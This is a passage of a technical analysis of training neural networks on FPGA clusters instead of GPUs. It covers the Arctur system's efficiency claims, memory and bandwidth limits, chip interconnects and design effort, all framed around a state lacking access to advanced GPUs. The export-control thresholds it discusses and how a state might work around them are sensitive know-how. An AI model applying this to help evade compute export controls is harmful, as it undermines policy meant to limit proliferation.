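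Levin and colleagues, however, claim in their abstract to have shown experimentally that one Arctur block is 56% more energy-efficient than 16 DGX A100s. The body of the paper contains no such measurement. The figure probably comes from a projection for four blocks, which would sustain 1.77 PFLOPS (thousand TFLOPS) and draw about 50 kilowatts. They estimate that matching this speed would take 16 DGX A100s drawing 78.4 kilowatts, about 57% more.

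This projection depends on how well each system scales. Levin and colleagues cite results in which 128 A100s trained ResNet-50 only 79 times as fast as one, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results. They assume no comparable loss for Arctur. Without the GPUs' loss, the projection would favour Nvidia even in TF32, because four Arctur blocks drawing 50 kilowatts would perform 35.4 billion operations per joule, fewer than a single DGX A100.

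Levin and colleagues expect a full rack of 16 blocks to reach about 7 PFLOPS on 0.21 megawatts and to match 12 racks of DGX A100s that draw 0.46 megawatts. Such a rack would contain 1,536 FPGAs, 128 times as many as they used in the experiment. The Nvidia systems do lose efficiency as they scale, but the losses are large partly because ResNet-50 is a small network to divide among hundreds or thousands of GPUs. The comparison again leaves out mixed precision.

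### Earlier training systems

Few researchers have worked on training with FPGAs. Yan and colleagues reviewed 287 machine-learning papers from six years of leading FPGA conferences and found that 81% were about speeding up inference and 13% were about training. Another survey, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), attributes the shortage of training research partly to the chips' small memories and low peak speeds, and partly to how quickly training methods change.

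In 2016, Zhao, Fu and colleagues described in *F-CNN* what they believed to be the first integrated FPGA system for training convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. Their FPGAs were too small to hold circuits for every layer, so the system loaded a circuit for one layer, ran it, and replaced it with the circuit for the next, first forwards through the network and then backwards. An ordinary processor updated the weights. The convolution circuits reached 62 billion operations per second in FP32, about 1/75 of what each Arctur FPGA sustained in its narrower format. The system trained LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, about four times as fast as a conventional processor.

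Three years later, *FPDeep* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design much closer to Arctur's. It spread a convolutional network over a chain of FPGAs as one continuous pipeline that ran the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient calculation at the same time. Several chips could share a large layer, and a chip with spare memory could store weights for its neighbours, which let the convolutional layers train using only on-chip memory. Weight updates in such a pipeline are slightly out of step, which could slow learning, but in software tests on small photographs the network learned at about the same rate as with conventional training.

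Geng and colleagues used their eight FPGA boards to check a simulator, which they then ran for larger clusters. In a simulated cluster of 15 FPGAs, each chip performed about 1.2 trillion operations per second, and fewer than 5% of the pipeline's stages were idle. These results support Arctur's main idea but are weaker evidence about speed than a measurement on real hardware.

GPUs have sped up much more than FPGAs since *FPDeep*. *FPDeep* reports similar speeds for the two chips on AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with 1.16 trillion operations per second for each FPGA and 1.39 trillion for an Nvidia Titan X. An Arctur FPGA sustains about four times as much as one in *FPDeep*, while an A100 in mixed precision sustains about 45 times as much as that Titan X. These ratios are rough because the networks and number formats differ. Much of the GPUs' gain came from fixed circuits for matrix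 multiplication, which the Titan X did not have.

### Other measurements since 2025

Other recent experiments are much smaller. *LocalTrain* is one of the few to measure complete training runs on a real FPGA. Its KV260 board sustained 31 billion multiply-adds per second, about 30% of the design's peak. Unlike Arctur, the design runs all the layers one after another on a single matrix engine. The early layers use that engine poorly. Each set of their results takes only 36 or 72 steps to compute but 128 transfers to move out, so the multipliers may have to wait. An FPGA therefore doesn't get high utilisation automatically, and Arctur's result is due in large part to its pipeline.

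*LocalTrain* also compares the KV260 with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Hardware and method | Accuracy | Time, seconds | Energy, kilojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV260, integer training with local classifiers | 76.6% | 4,672 | 19.6 |
| Jetson, same integer method | 76.6% | 2,515 | 32.9 |
| Jetson, local classifiers in FP32 | 74.4% | 1,198 | 17.6 |
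| Jetson, ordinary training in FP32 | 79.9% | 2,852 | 43.2 |

The FPGA used 40% less energy than the Jetson when both ran the same integer method, but that method suits the FPGA better than the GPU. When the Jetson trained with local classifiers in FP32, for which it has well-optimised software, it finished almost four times as fast as the FPGA and used slightly less energy, but its accuracy was about two percentage points lower. As with Arctur and TF32, the FPGA's advantage depends on which method the GPU uses. The energy figures are only roughly comparable because the two boards measure power at different points.

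The closest result for Versal chips comes from *AP-DRL* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Its software decides whether to run each layer on the chip's ordinary processor, programmable logic or AI engines. The study targeted AMD's VEK280 board, which has 304 AI engines, the same number as the VC2802. The engines ran at 1 gigahertz and the logic at 245 megahertz.

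The programmable logic was faster for very small layers because the engines take longer to start a task. For larger layers, the engines were faster because of their higher clock speed. BF16 sped up training only when there was enough arithmetic. It slowed training for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, because synchronizing copies of the weights took too long. With hidden layers of 4,096 and 3,072 units, it cut the training time from 2,175 to 730 milliseconds. The mixed design was up to 4.2 times as fast as an earlier method that used programmable logic, and up to 3.8 times as fast as the engines alone in FP32.

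These results give little indication of how much of the VC2802's 101 TFLOPS peak a training run could use. Li and colleagues ran everything in hardware emulation, a detailed simulation of the chip, and reported relative speeds but no utilisation figure. Their largest workload needed about 106 million operations per training example, less than 1/200 of what ResNet-50 needs per image.

AMD's AI engines have also helped to train a language model, though in a laptop processor with no FPGA logic. In *Unlocking the AMD Neural Processing Unit for ML Training on the Client*, Rösti and Franz (2025) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, meaning that they continued training a finished model. They moved its matrix multiplications from the laptop's CPU to the AI engines. The multiplications ran 2.8 times as fast, but training as a whole ran only 1.7 times as fast because the remaining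 work stayed on the CPU. This is evidence that the engines can handle the arithmetic of transformer training, although the array was small and the baseline was a laptop CPU.

Work on ordinary FPGAs has often involved even smaller networks. *InstantFT* (2025) describes fine-tuning a network similar to LeNet-5. *Hardware acceleration for ultra-fast Neural Network training on FPGA* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, reports a hardware test with 16 artificial neurons on a large AMD board.

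### From image networks to transformers

A state seeking advanced AI would probably care most about transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. In some ways they suit a pipeline better than ResNet-50 does. A transformer consists mainly of identical layers, so its work is easier to divide evenly among chips. It also normalises each token's values separately, so a circuit has to wait for only a few thousand numbers, which a small buffer can hold, instead of a whole batch.

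Attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, is harder to fit into a pipeline. For each token, the circuit computes scores against the earlier tokens and divides them by a total that it doesn't know until it has processed them all. This wait interrupts the pipeline, as batch normalisation does. GPU software avoids it by working in blocks and correcting a running total, and an FPGA could do the same. But attention also takes more work as the text gets longer, while a pipeline has a fixed number of multipliers for each step, so a circuit balanced for short texts would not stay balanced on long ones.

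Model size is the bigger obstacle. In the 18-bit format, ResNet-50's weights take up less than 60 megabytes, and the 12 FPGAs in the Arctur test together have more than 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 280 times as many weights as ResNet-50. A pipeline for it would need far more chips or have to keep fetching weights from slower memory.

Researchers have trained a transformer on a single FPGA, but only a small one with heavily compressed weights, as *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) describes. The better-known results for larger models are for inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites DFX, a system of four AMD cards that generates about 120 tokens per second with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. At 2 operations per parameter for each token,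 that is

120 × 2 × 1.5 × 10⁹ = 0.36 × 10¹² operations per second

or 0.09 TFLOPS per card, about 1/50 of what each Arctur FPGA sustained. Generating text for one user leaves most multipliers idle because the chip must read all the weights for every token. Training processes many tokens at once and should do much better, so DFX doesn't show that transformer training would be this slow. It does mean that success in inference is no evidence of high sustained throughput.

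GPUs use more of their capacity on large transformers than on ResNet-50 because the larger matrices keep more of the arithmetic units busy. Meta reported a utilisation of 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. A pipeline that kept Arctur's 72.6% would have only 1.8 times the utilisation of a GPU at 40%. An A100 at 40% would sustain about 125 TFLOPS, equal to 27 VU37Ps at the speed they reached on ResNet-50.

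## Memory capacity, bandwidth and links between chips

Training a model with 7 billion parameters normally takes at least 112 gigabytes of memory, and a VU37P has only 8 gigabytes of HBM. A state using these FPGAs would have to divide the model among at least 14 of them and move data between them on every training step. In theory this is feasible for Arctur, because its memory and links are fast relative to the modest amount of arithmetic each chip does. Versal chips with AI engines do far more arithmetic, but they depend on ordinary DDR memory, which is often too slow to keep the engines busy.

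### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The 112-gigabyte figure comes from a standard rule for training with Adam in mixed precision. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights, 2 for their gradients, 4 for a reference copy of the weights in FP32, and 8 for Adam's two running averages, also in FP32:

2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 bytes per parameter

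The reference copy of the weights is kept in FP32 because most updates are tiny. BF16 has a 7-bit fraction, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value. In FP32, many such changes can add up.

The weights are a small part of the memory needed for training. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, of which the 16-bit weights take 140. *ZeRO* (2019), an early paper on the problem, gives the example of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's weights take only 3 gigabytes, but standard software could not train it on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory.

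Dividing a machine's memory by 16 bytes gives an upper limit on the size of model it can train:

- one VU37P: 8 × 10⁹ ÷ 16 = 0.5 billion parameters
- one Arctur block of 96 FPGAs: 768 × 10⁹ ÷ 16 = 48 billion parameters

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 5 billion parameters, and the newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, enough for 18 billion. Nvidia's DGX A100 server, with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, could hold 40 billion. An Arctur block has slightly more memory than that server and roughly matches its speed on ResNet-50.

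However, Arctur's memory is split into much smaller pieces. If a 48-billion-parameter model had 60 layers, each layer would have 800 million parameters and need 12.8 gigabytes of memory. An H100 could hold six such layers, while a VU37P couldn't hold one.

Engineers can also move the reference weights and Adam's averages to cheaper DDR memory outside the package, because the chip uses them only once per step. These make up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so a VU37P's HBM could then hold the remaining data for up to 2 billion parameters. Levin and colleagues list no DDR memory for Arctur, so this would probably require a new board.

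### Room for activations

The 16 bytes do not include activations, the intermediate results saved for the backward pass. These grow with the amount of text in the batch. For long texts they outgrow everything else in memory, according to *InternEvo* (2024), a paper on training with long sequences.

Take a 7-billion-parameter transformer with 32 layers, in which 4,096 numbers represent each token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the input to one layer takes up

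4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 34 megabytes

and the inputs to all 32 layers take up about 1.1 gigabytes. The backward pass also needs results from inside each layer, which would raise the total more than tenfold. Developers often save only the layer inputs and recompute the rest, which adds about 30% to the computation, as *InternEvo* reports.

Arctur's image-recognition design stores intermediate values instead of recomputing them. For each convolutional layer, Levin and colleagues write the layer's inputs and its results before and after the activation function to HBM. The 12 FPGAs in their test had 96 gigabytes of HBM, which is ample for a network as small as ResNet-50, but a large language model would leave much less space free.

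### The roofline bound

Capacity determines whether a model fits, and bandwidth limits how fast it can train. The link between bandwidth and speed is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model, a standard tool of performance analysis, gives the upper limit:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

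Memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed when the arithmetic intensity of the workload is below the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. Above that ratio, the arithmetic units are the limit.

For the VU37P, the bandwidth follows from AMD's specifications. Each of its two HBM stacks has 16 channels of 64 bits, and AMD's *Virtex UltraScale+ FPGA Data Sheet* (2024) gives a maximum rate of 1,800 megabits per second for each data line:

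2 × 16 × 64 × 1.8 × 10⁹ ÷ 8 ≈ 461 × 10⁹ bytes per second

With a peak of 6.36 TFLOPS, the crossover is at about 14 operations per byte. The table compares this with other chips.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Peak, TFLOPS | Operations per byte needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU37P | 461 | 6.36 | 14 |
| Versal HBM series, top figures | 819 | 17.5 | 21 |
| VC2802 | 76.8 | 101 | 1,315 |
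| 2VE3858 | 170 | 92 | 541 |
| A100, 80 GB | 2,039 | 312 | 153 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 989 | 295 |

The VU37P has about a seventh of the H100's bandwidth but less than 1/150 of its peak arithmetic, so its memory can easily supply data as fast as the chip can process it. The 27 VU37Ps estimated earlier to match one A100 on a large transformer would together have 216 gigabytes of HBM and 12 terabytes per second of bandwidth, several times what the A100 has.

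The Versal HBM series is AMD's newer family of FPGAs with built-in memory. AMD's *Versal HBM Series Product Brief* lists up to 32 gigabytes, enough for 2 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, and 17.5 TFLOPS from the DSP blocks. These chips are better suited to training than the VU37P, but they have no AI engines.

### AI engines on DDR memory

The VC2802 has the engines but no HBM. AMD lists its memory bus as 192 bits wide, which gives 76.8 gigabytes per second at 3,200 megabits per second per line. AMD quotes the same bandwidth for the Alveo V70, a discontinued inference card with this type of chip.

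Matrix multiplication can reach a very high arithmetic intensity because the chip uses each number many times. For a square layer of width h and a group of T tokens, with 16-bit numbers, the chip performs 2 × T × h² operations. At best, it reads the inputs and weights once and writes the results once:

intensity = 2 × T × h² ÷ (2 × (2 × T × h + h²)) = T × h ÷ (2 × T + h)

The next table applies this formula to a layer of width 4,096. Each speed is the roofline limit in TFLOPS.

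| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | VU37P | VC2802 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 128 | 120 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 404 |
| 1,024 | 683 | 6.4 | 52 | 989 |
| 4,096 | 1,365 | 6.4 | 101 | 989 |

With 8 tokens at a time, a load typical of inference, the VU37P's limit is six times that of the VC2802. Training can process thousands of tokens together, so in principle the VC2802 can still reach its peak. To do so, it would have to keep the layer's entire 34-megabyte weight matrix in its AI engines' 57 megabytes of memory, and it would have almost no bandwidth left for anything else.

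That is a serious problem because many training steps do little arithmetic. Suppose the chip writes this layer's results to DDR memory, then reads them back, normalises them and writes them again. The normalisation alone moves 67 megabytes, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, while the matrix multiplication takes 1.4 milliseconds at peak speed. On a VU37P, the same transfer would take 0.15 milliseconds and the multiplication almost 22.

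Engineers can reduce this traffic by normalising the results before they leave the chip. The V70's internal memory has a bandwidth of 47.6 terabytes per second, about 620 times that of its DDR. But the backward pass still needs the saved activations, and the optimiser has to read and write about 28 bytes per parameter at the end of each step. For a billion parameters, that takes 0.36 seconds over the VC2802's memory bus.

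Newer DDR memory helps somewhat. AMD lists up to 170 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for its second-generation AI Edge chips. At that speed, the 2VE3858's crossover falls to 541 operations per byte, still nearly twice the H100's. Buyers of Versal chips therefore have to choose between fast arithmetic and fast memory.

### A transformer trained in on-chip memory

Another approach is to shrink the model until it fits in the FPGA's on-chip memory. Tian, Lu and colleagues did this in *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, using the AMD Alveo U50, a card whose FPGA has about 28.4 megabytes of on-chip memory. They trained transformers with uncompressed sizes of 36.7 to 93.5 megabytes, or roughly 9 to 23 million parameters in FP32.

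The method is called tensor-train compression. One of the model's weight matrices has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. Because 768 = 12 × 8 × 8, three digits can identify each row and three more each column. For every digit, the chip stores a small matrix for each value the digit can take. To find the weight at a given position, one multiplies together the six small matrices that match its digits. With the sizes that Tian and colleagues chose, the small matrices contain 4,896 numbers in total, about 1/120 of the original.

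This form can't represent every possible weight matrix. Training adjusts the small matrices directly, so it searches only among the weights they can produce. The chip never has to rebuild the full matrix. It combines the small matrices from both ends towards the middle and brings in the input late. For a 32-token text, this takes about 1/22 of the arithmetic of an ordinary layer.

Compression reduced the models to between 1.2 and 1.8 megabytes, small enough for all the weights and gradients to fit on the chip, although some activations still go to outside memory. The task used ATIS, a set of airline enquiries, and required the model to identify what the customer wants and label details such as cities and dates. The largest compressed model identified the purpose of 97.0% of test enquiries, against 96.4% for the uncompressed version, and labelled 97.2% of the details correctly, against 97.5%.

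Tian and colleagues compared the U50 with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a GPU for gaming PCs:

| Model and method | Seconds per pass through the data | Energy per pass, kilojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 36.7 MB, ordinary training on GPU | 47 | 7.1 |
| 36.7 MB, compressed training on GPU | 129 | 17.8 |
| 36.7 MB, compressed training on FPGA | 191 | 5.1 |
| 93.5 MB, ordinary training on GPU | 108 | 16.4 |
| 93.5 MB, compressed training on GPU | 324 | 44.7 |
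| 93.5 MB, compressed training on FPGA | 482 | 13.0 |

The paper's headline claim, that the FPGA used up to 4.0 times less energy, compares it with a GPU running an older version of the compressed method, which suits GPUs badly because it consists of many small steps in sequence. Ordinary training on the GPU used only 1.26 to 1.38 times as much energy as the FPGA and was more than four times as fast. The FPGA's time and power figures come from the design software's reports, while the GPU's are measurements.

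The GPU was probably far from fully used, too. Tian and colleagues trained on one sentence at a time, and ATIS has only about 5,000 training sentences. Ordinary training of the smallest model therefore ran at roughly 0.2 TFLOPS, less than 1% of the RTX 3090's peak FP32 rate.

This experiment is weak evidence about large models. ATIS is too easy to show how much worse compression makes a model, since the smallest uncompressed model did about as well as one two and a half times its size. A language model trained on trillions of tokens has much more to learn, and a restricted set of weights might limit how much it can learn. Even if the same 52-fold compression worked for 7 billion parameters, the weights would take up about 540 megabytes in FP32, which is as much as the on-chip memory of 19 U50s holds. Activations would need additional space, because the compression applies to weights and the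 texts would be much longer than 32 tokens.

*NeuronFabric* (Ukladchikov, 2026) proposes keeping Adam's data on the chip as well. The design updates each weight as soon as its gradient is ready, so it doesn't store gradients. It also omits the FP32 reference copy, which brings the total down to 10 bytes per parameter. A model with 334,000 parameters would need 3.34 megabytes, leaving 0.66 megabytes free on an AMD ZCU102 board.

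Ukladchikov has tested the method only in software, not on an FPGA. After training on Shakespeare's plays, the model had a loss of 1.54, compared with 1.52 for a version entirely in FP32. Rounding weights to BF16 can erase updates that are small compared with the weights, yet Ukladchikov argues that BF16 is precise enough because Adam's steps are small in this way. A test on one tiny model can't settle whether this would harm longer training runs.

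### Dividing a model among chips

Larger models need many chips, and engineers have three main ways to divide the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives every chip a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The chips combine their gradients before each update.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix among several chips, which must combine their partial results within every layer.
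- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip different layers. A chip passes its results to the next one on the forward pass and passes gradients back on the backward pass.

Plain data parallelism is impossible if the model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers can instead shard the model, so that each chip permanently stores only part of the weights, gradients and optimiser data. The chips send each other the missing weights before computing each layer and discard them afterwards. Mehta calculates that sharding a 70-billion-parameter model across eight chips reduces the memory per chip from 1,120 to 140 gigabytes, excluding activations, but increases the data each chip sends per step from 245 to 368 gigabytes.

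A 7-billion-parameter transformer could use the same pipeline approach as Arctur's existing design, with one layer on each of 32 FPGAs. Each chip would need 3.5 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimiser data. With up to 32 texts in progress, saved layer inputs would take another 1.1 gigabytes, leaving more than 3 gigabytes for other results. The model would fit on a third of an Arctur block.

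A long pipeline wastes time at the start and end of each batch, when some chips have nothing to do. With 32 stages and a batch of 256 texts, the idle share is

(32 − 1) ÷ (256 + 32 − 1) ≈ 11%

Spreading the same batch over 96 stages would raise it to 27%. Slow chips make this worse because speeding up the pipeline takes more of them.

### Arctur's links and Nvidia's

Each Arctur board connects its six FPGAs in a row, with up to 576 gigabits per second in each direction between neighbours. A slower link of 384 gigabits per second joins the first and last chips to form a ring. Levin and colleagues also report 2.3 terabits per second between boards and up to 1.8 terabits per second between blocks. An H100's NVLink carries 3.6 terabits per second in each direction, more than six times the speed of the link between two neighbouring FPGAs. Switches let any two H100s in a server communicate at that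 speed, while data sent between FPGAs that aren't neighbours on an Arctur board has to pass through the chips between them.

The usual method of combining gradients also arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip sends pieces of its gradients to the next, which adds its own, and the finished sums then travel round again. With N chips, each one sends

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

A model with 0.4 billion parameters is small enough for one VU37P, and its 16-bit gradients take up 0.8 gigabytes. When six FPGAs exchange these gradients in a ring, each sends 1.33 gigabytes. The slowest link carries 48 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes about 28 milliseconds.

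The table compares this with six H100s and adds examples for the other two methods, using one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. Each chip or group processes 4,096 tokens. The percentages are transfer time divided by computing time, assuming a VU37P sustains the same 4.62 TFLOPS as on ResNet-50 and an H100 sustains 40% of its peak.

| Exchange | Sent by each chip | Arctur | H100 with NVLink |
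|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism: gradients among six chips | 1.33 GB | 28 ms (1.3%) | 3.0 ms (12%) |
| Tensor parallelism: four exchanges for one layer split six ways | 224 MB | 4.7 ms (2.4%) | 0.5 ms (22%) |
| Pipeline parallelism: one hand-off to the next chip | 34 MB | 0.47 ms (0.1%) | 0.07 ms (1.6%) |

Arctur's transfers take six to nine times as long, but they matter less because the FPGAs take much longer to compute. The pipeline hand-off adds almost no time, and sharding also seems to add little. If all 96 FPGAs in a block shared a 7-billion-parameter model and each processed one text, they would spend about 0.9 seconds on transfers and 37 seconds on computing. However, every chip would then have to run all the layers in turn on general-purpose matrix circuits, and *LocalTrain* reached only about 30% utilisation that way.

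The links between blocks are also fast enough. If many blocks each trained a copy of a 40-billion-parameter model, each copy's gradients would take up 80 gigabytes, so each block would send about 160 gigabytes per step. That would take 0.7 seconds at 1.8 terabits per second, while computing on 16 texts would take a block about 35 seconds. A DGX H100 server, with 3.2 terabits per second of network links, could send the same data in 0.4 seconds.

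These comparisons favour Arctur because each FPGA processes as much text per step as an H100. A cluster of FPGAs that matched a group of H100s in total speed would have many more chips, so each would process a much smaller part of the batch. The computation would then take the same time on both, but combining gradients within a board would take about nine times as long on Arctur. Larger batches would spread that time over more text, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns per step.

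The VU37P could support faster links than Arctur uses. Its 96 transceivers can together send 3.1 terabits per second, not far below an H100's NVLink. But a total transceiver speed above 500 gigabits per second also brings an FPGA under US export controls. Ready-made cards have much slower links. Xilinx's *VCK5000*, a card with the VC1902, has two 100-gigabit network ports, and the V70 connects only through its server's PCIe slot. The fastest of them, the Alveo V80 with a Versal HBM chip, has 800 gigabits per second of networking. A state that wanted links like Arctur's would have to design its own boards.

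## The programming burden

A state with suitable FPGAs and boards would still need a circuit that trains the model it wants. Designing one takes a skilled team months, whereas a GPU programmer can often do the equivalent in a few lines of code. In the best available estimate, from Arctur, Levin and colleagues put the development work needed to train ResNet-50 on 12 FPGAs at a year and a half with conventional design methods, and at three months with a library of ready-made blocks. AI agents can now write much of the hardware code, but the complete neural-network circuits they have built so far are for inference, and many contain errors that standard tests miss.

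### From code to bitstream

Engineers can describe a circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), where they decide what happens on every clock tick, or they can write C or C++ and have a high-level synthesis (HLS) compiler generate the RTL. AMD's *Vitis Application Development Flow* tells engineers to simulate the code, compile it, check the result, read the performance reports and repeat until the design is fast enough.

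The later steps are the same for both. *Exploring and optimizing the Vivado Flow on large FPGA designs* (Kachkachi, 2026) describes them for Vivado, AMD's design software. Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's parts and connections. Placement and routing then fit the netlist to the chip. Before writing the bitstream, engineers use timing analysis to check whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick.

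Designs often fail the timing check. The work of fixing them is known as timing closure. Slack is the time left over on the slowest path, and it is negative if the signal arrives late. Gu, Youngman and colleagues (2026), in *LATCH*, give the resulting speed limit, with times in nanoseconds:

maximum clock frequency in megahertz = 1,000 ÷ (clock period − slack)

Kachkachi wanted to run a particle detector circuit at 160 megahertz, a period of 6.25 nanoseconds. None of 260 combinations of Vivado's built-in settings succeeded. The best missed the required period by 0.42 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 150 megahertz. The circuit met the target only after Kachkachi rewrote part of the RTL to split a long calculation into shorter steps. The design was small and used 18% of the chip's lookup tables.

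HLS makes the code shorter but can hide timing problems until late in the design process. *OpenURMA* (2026), which describes circuits for a network protocol, reports a circuit for which the HLS compiler predicted 490 megahertz. After routing, the slowest path took 0.449 nanoseconds longer than the 322-megahertz target allowed, which limited the circuit to about 281 megahertz. The delay came from the wiring around a memory, and the developers had to change how the circuit stored its data. *hlslib* (2019), a collection of tools for HLS developers, says that tracing a fault in the finished circuit back to the C++ code can be nearly impossible.

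### Hours for each change

Builds take from half an hour to a day or more. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out FPGA servers and says its example designs take 30 to 90 minutes to build. In *StreamBlocks* (2021), each version of a design for a large AMD card took three to five hours to build, or about a week for all the versions of one benchmark. Running 20 builds at once on three servers cut the week to a day. *hlslib* mentions up to a day for bigger designs, and *LATCH* mentions hours or even days.

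Faster compilers speed up only the early steps of a build. *SPMW* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) presents a programming method that compiles each type of unit once and then copies it. For an array of 1,024 multiply-add units, HLS took less than two minutes, but the whole build took 89 minutes. The array used one DSP block per unit, or about a ninth of the DSP blocks on a VU37P.

A researcher training on GPUs can usually change a network by editing a few lines in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. PyTorch calls matrix routines that Nvidia has already compiled and tuned, so the new version can start within seconds or minutes. PyTorch also works out the backward pass automatically.

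An FPGA engineer also has to provide a circuit for the backward pass, which is larger than the forward one. In Arctur's design for a convolutional layer, the forward pass has three processing blocks, for convolution, normalisation and activation. The backward pass has seven blocks that compute gradients and update stored values, and six more that reorder data for the next block.

### Tools for models that are already trained

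FPGA manufacturers offer software that turns neural networks into circuits, but it is for inference, not training. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite Handbook* describes a process that starts with a trained model from PyTorch or a similar framework. The software converts the weights and activations to narrower number formats, assigns the operations to hardware and produces a block that engineers can add to a larger design. Altera now sells this tool, and its 2026 version can generate dedicated RTL for a network. The company claims 28 times lower inference latency with 80% fewer resources.

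AMD's tools have the same limit. According to Levin and colleagues, Vitis AI adapts and deploys pretrained models, and FINN generates circuits for networks that use integers of only a few bits. They conclude that training needs its own RTL design.

These tools therefore lack backward passes, optimisers and collective communication, in which chips exchange gradients and weights. Yan and colleagues list adaptive learning rates and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, among the features that complicate the hardware. Nvidia supplies a tested library for collective communication, but an FPGA team would have to build and debug its own for thousands of chips.

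Engineers could still reuse parts of an inference design for the forward pass, provided its number format is wide enough for training.

### A year and a half, then three months

Levin and colleagues built a library of blocks for convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, several types of normalisation and activation, and the matching circuits for gradients and weight updates. Every block is available in FP32, TF32, BF16 and Arctur's 18-bit format. A prototype program calculates how many multipliers each layer should get and assembles the blocks into a pipeline. These tools made development up to six times as fast.

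The three months exclude the time spent creating the library, and Levin and colleagues give no team size. They also had years of experience with reconfigurable computers, so a new team would probably need longer. Other FPGA projects have been slow too. In *A High-Fidelity Flow Solver for Unstructured Meshes on Field-Programmable Gate Arrays*, one part of a fluid simulation took most of two months to implement and optimise, even though the developers already had working designs for it.

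The library is for convolutional networks. It has some of what a transformer needs, including fully connected layers and layer normalisation, but Levin and colleagues list no block for attention. A team would have to design one, along with its backward pass, and then find a new way to divide the work among the chips.

Taking three months per design would severely slow a developer who changes architecture often. At that rate a team could try four designs a year, while a GPU researcher can try several in a day. Even a small change could take a lot of work in a pipeline like Arctur's, because a wider layer needs more multipliers and might force engineers to move other layers to different chips. With the library, such changes should take much less time than a new design, but every affected chip would still need a new build that meets its timing target.

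Some experiments, such as changing the training data or the learning rate, don't require a new circuit. A state could also test ideas on the few GPUs it has, or copy the architecture of a published model, and build an FPGA circuit only for the final run. If that run lasted many months, a three-month delay would be tolerable. This approach is much better suited to reproducing a known type of model than to competing at the frontier.

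### Overlays

Another way to avoid repeated builds is an overlay, a general-purpose processor made from the FPGA's programmable logic. Engineers design it and load its bitstream once. Programmers then control it with instructions, so a new network needs only new software, as on a GPU.

Chen and colleagues built a small overlay with a 16 × 16 grid of multiply-add units for INT8. A single instruction specifies where two matrices are stored, how large they are and what to do with the result. On a layer from Llama 3.2, a language model, the overlay took 1.1% more clock cycles than the theoretical minimum. Two older designs of the same kind were slower, mainly because they ran at lower clock speeds: Gemmini had about half the overlay's throughput and VTA about two-thirds.

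That result is for inference on 256 units, and a training overlay for a large FPGA would need thousands of floating-point units. It would also have to run normalisation, attention and weight updates, which use a matrix engine poorly or not at all. At the 30% utilisation that *LocalTrain* reached with a single matrix engine, a VU37P would sustain

0.30 × 6.36 ≈ 1.9 TFLOPS

compared with 4.62 TFLOPS in Arctur's pipeline, so the same work would take about 2.4 times as many chips. The penalty might be smaller for a large transformer, whose matrices keep an engine busier than *LocalTrain*'s small layers did. Clock speed could add to it, since the overlay that Chen and colleagues built reached 334 megahertz after routing and Arctur runs at 500.

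An overlay loses the FPGA's main advantage, a circuit made for one particular calculation. The result is a slower version of the matrix units that accelerators already have in fixed silicon. An overlay also needs its own compiler and library of routines, including those for the backward pass. Writing them is a large software project, but programmers can test a change without waiting hours for a build.

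AMD's AI engines offer some of the same convenience, because programmers can change the C++ code without redesigning the chip's logic. The engines also need training software, which Rösti and Franz had to write themselves when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a laptop.

### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents now handle small circuits well. Chen and colleagues asked five models to design an 8 × 8 multiplier array in three languages. All five succeeded in SystemVerilog, a common RTL language, and three succeeded in C++ for HLS. Fourteen of the 15 designs could be built, and all 14 met a 300-megahertz target after routing. Three of the models were Chinese, so a state without access to American AI could still use agents for such work. Results vary with the language and the task. In *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), 74% of AI-written Verilog designs for a very small FPGA worked from start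 to finish, compared with 48% across all the languages in the study.

Circuits for whole language models are much harder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, gave four leading agents the task of writing RTL that generates text with models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4. Their reference designs have between about 7,000 and 32,000 lines of code. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the tests, with a range across tasks:

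| Starting point | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|
| A working accelerator to adapt to a new model | 48–79% |
| Interfaces and basic parts, small four-layer model | 71–81% |
| Interfaces and basic parts, full-size model | 26–40% |

A low success rate matters less if the user can run many attempts and keep the best. Producing a full-size design from interfaces took 46 to 184 agent-hours per accepted result, including failed attempts, or about two to eight days for a single agent.

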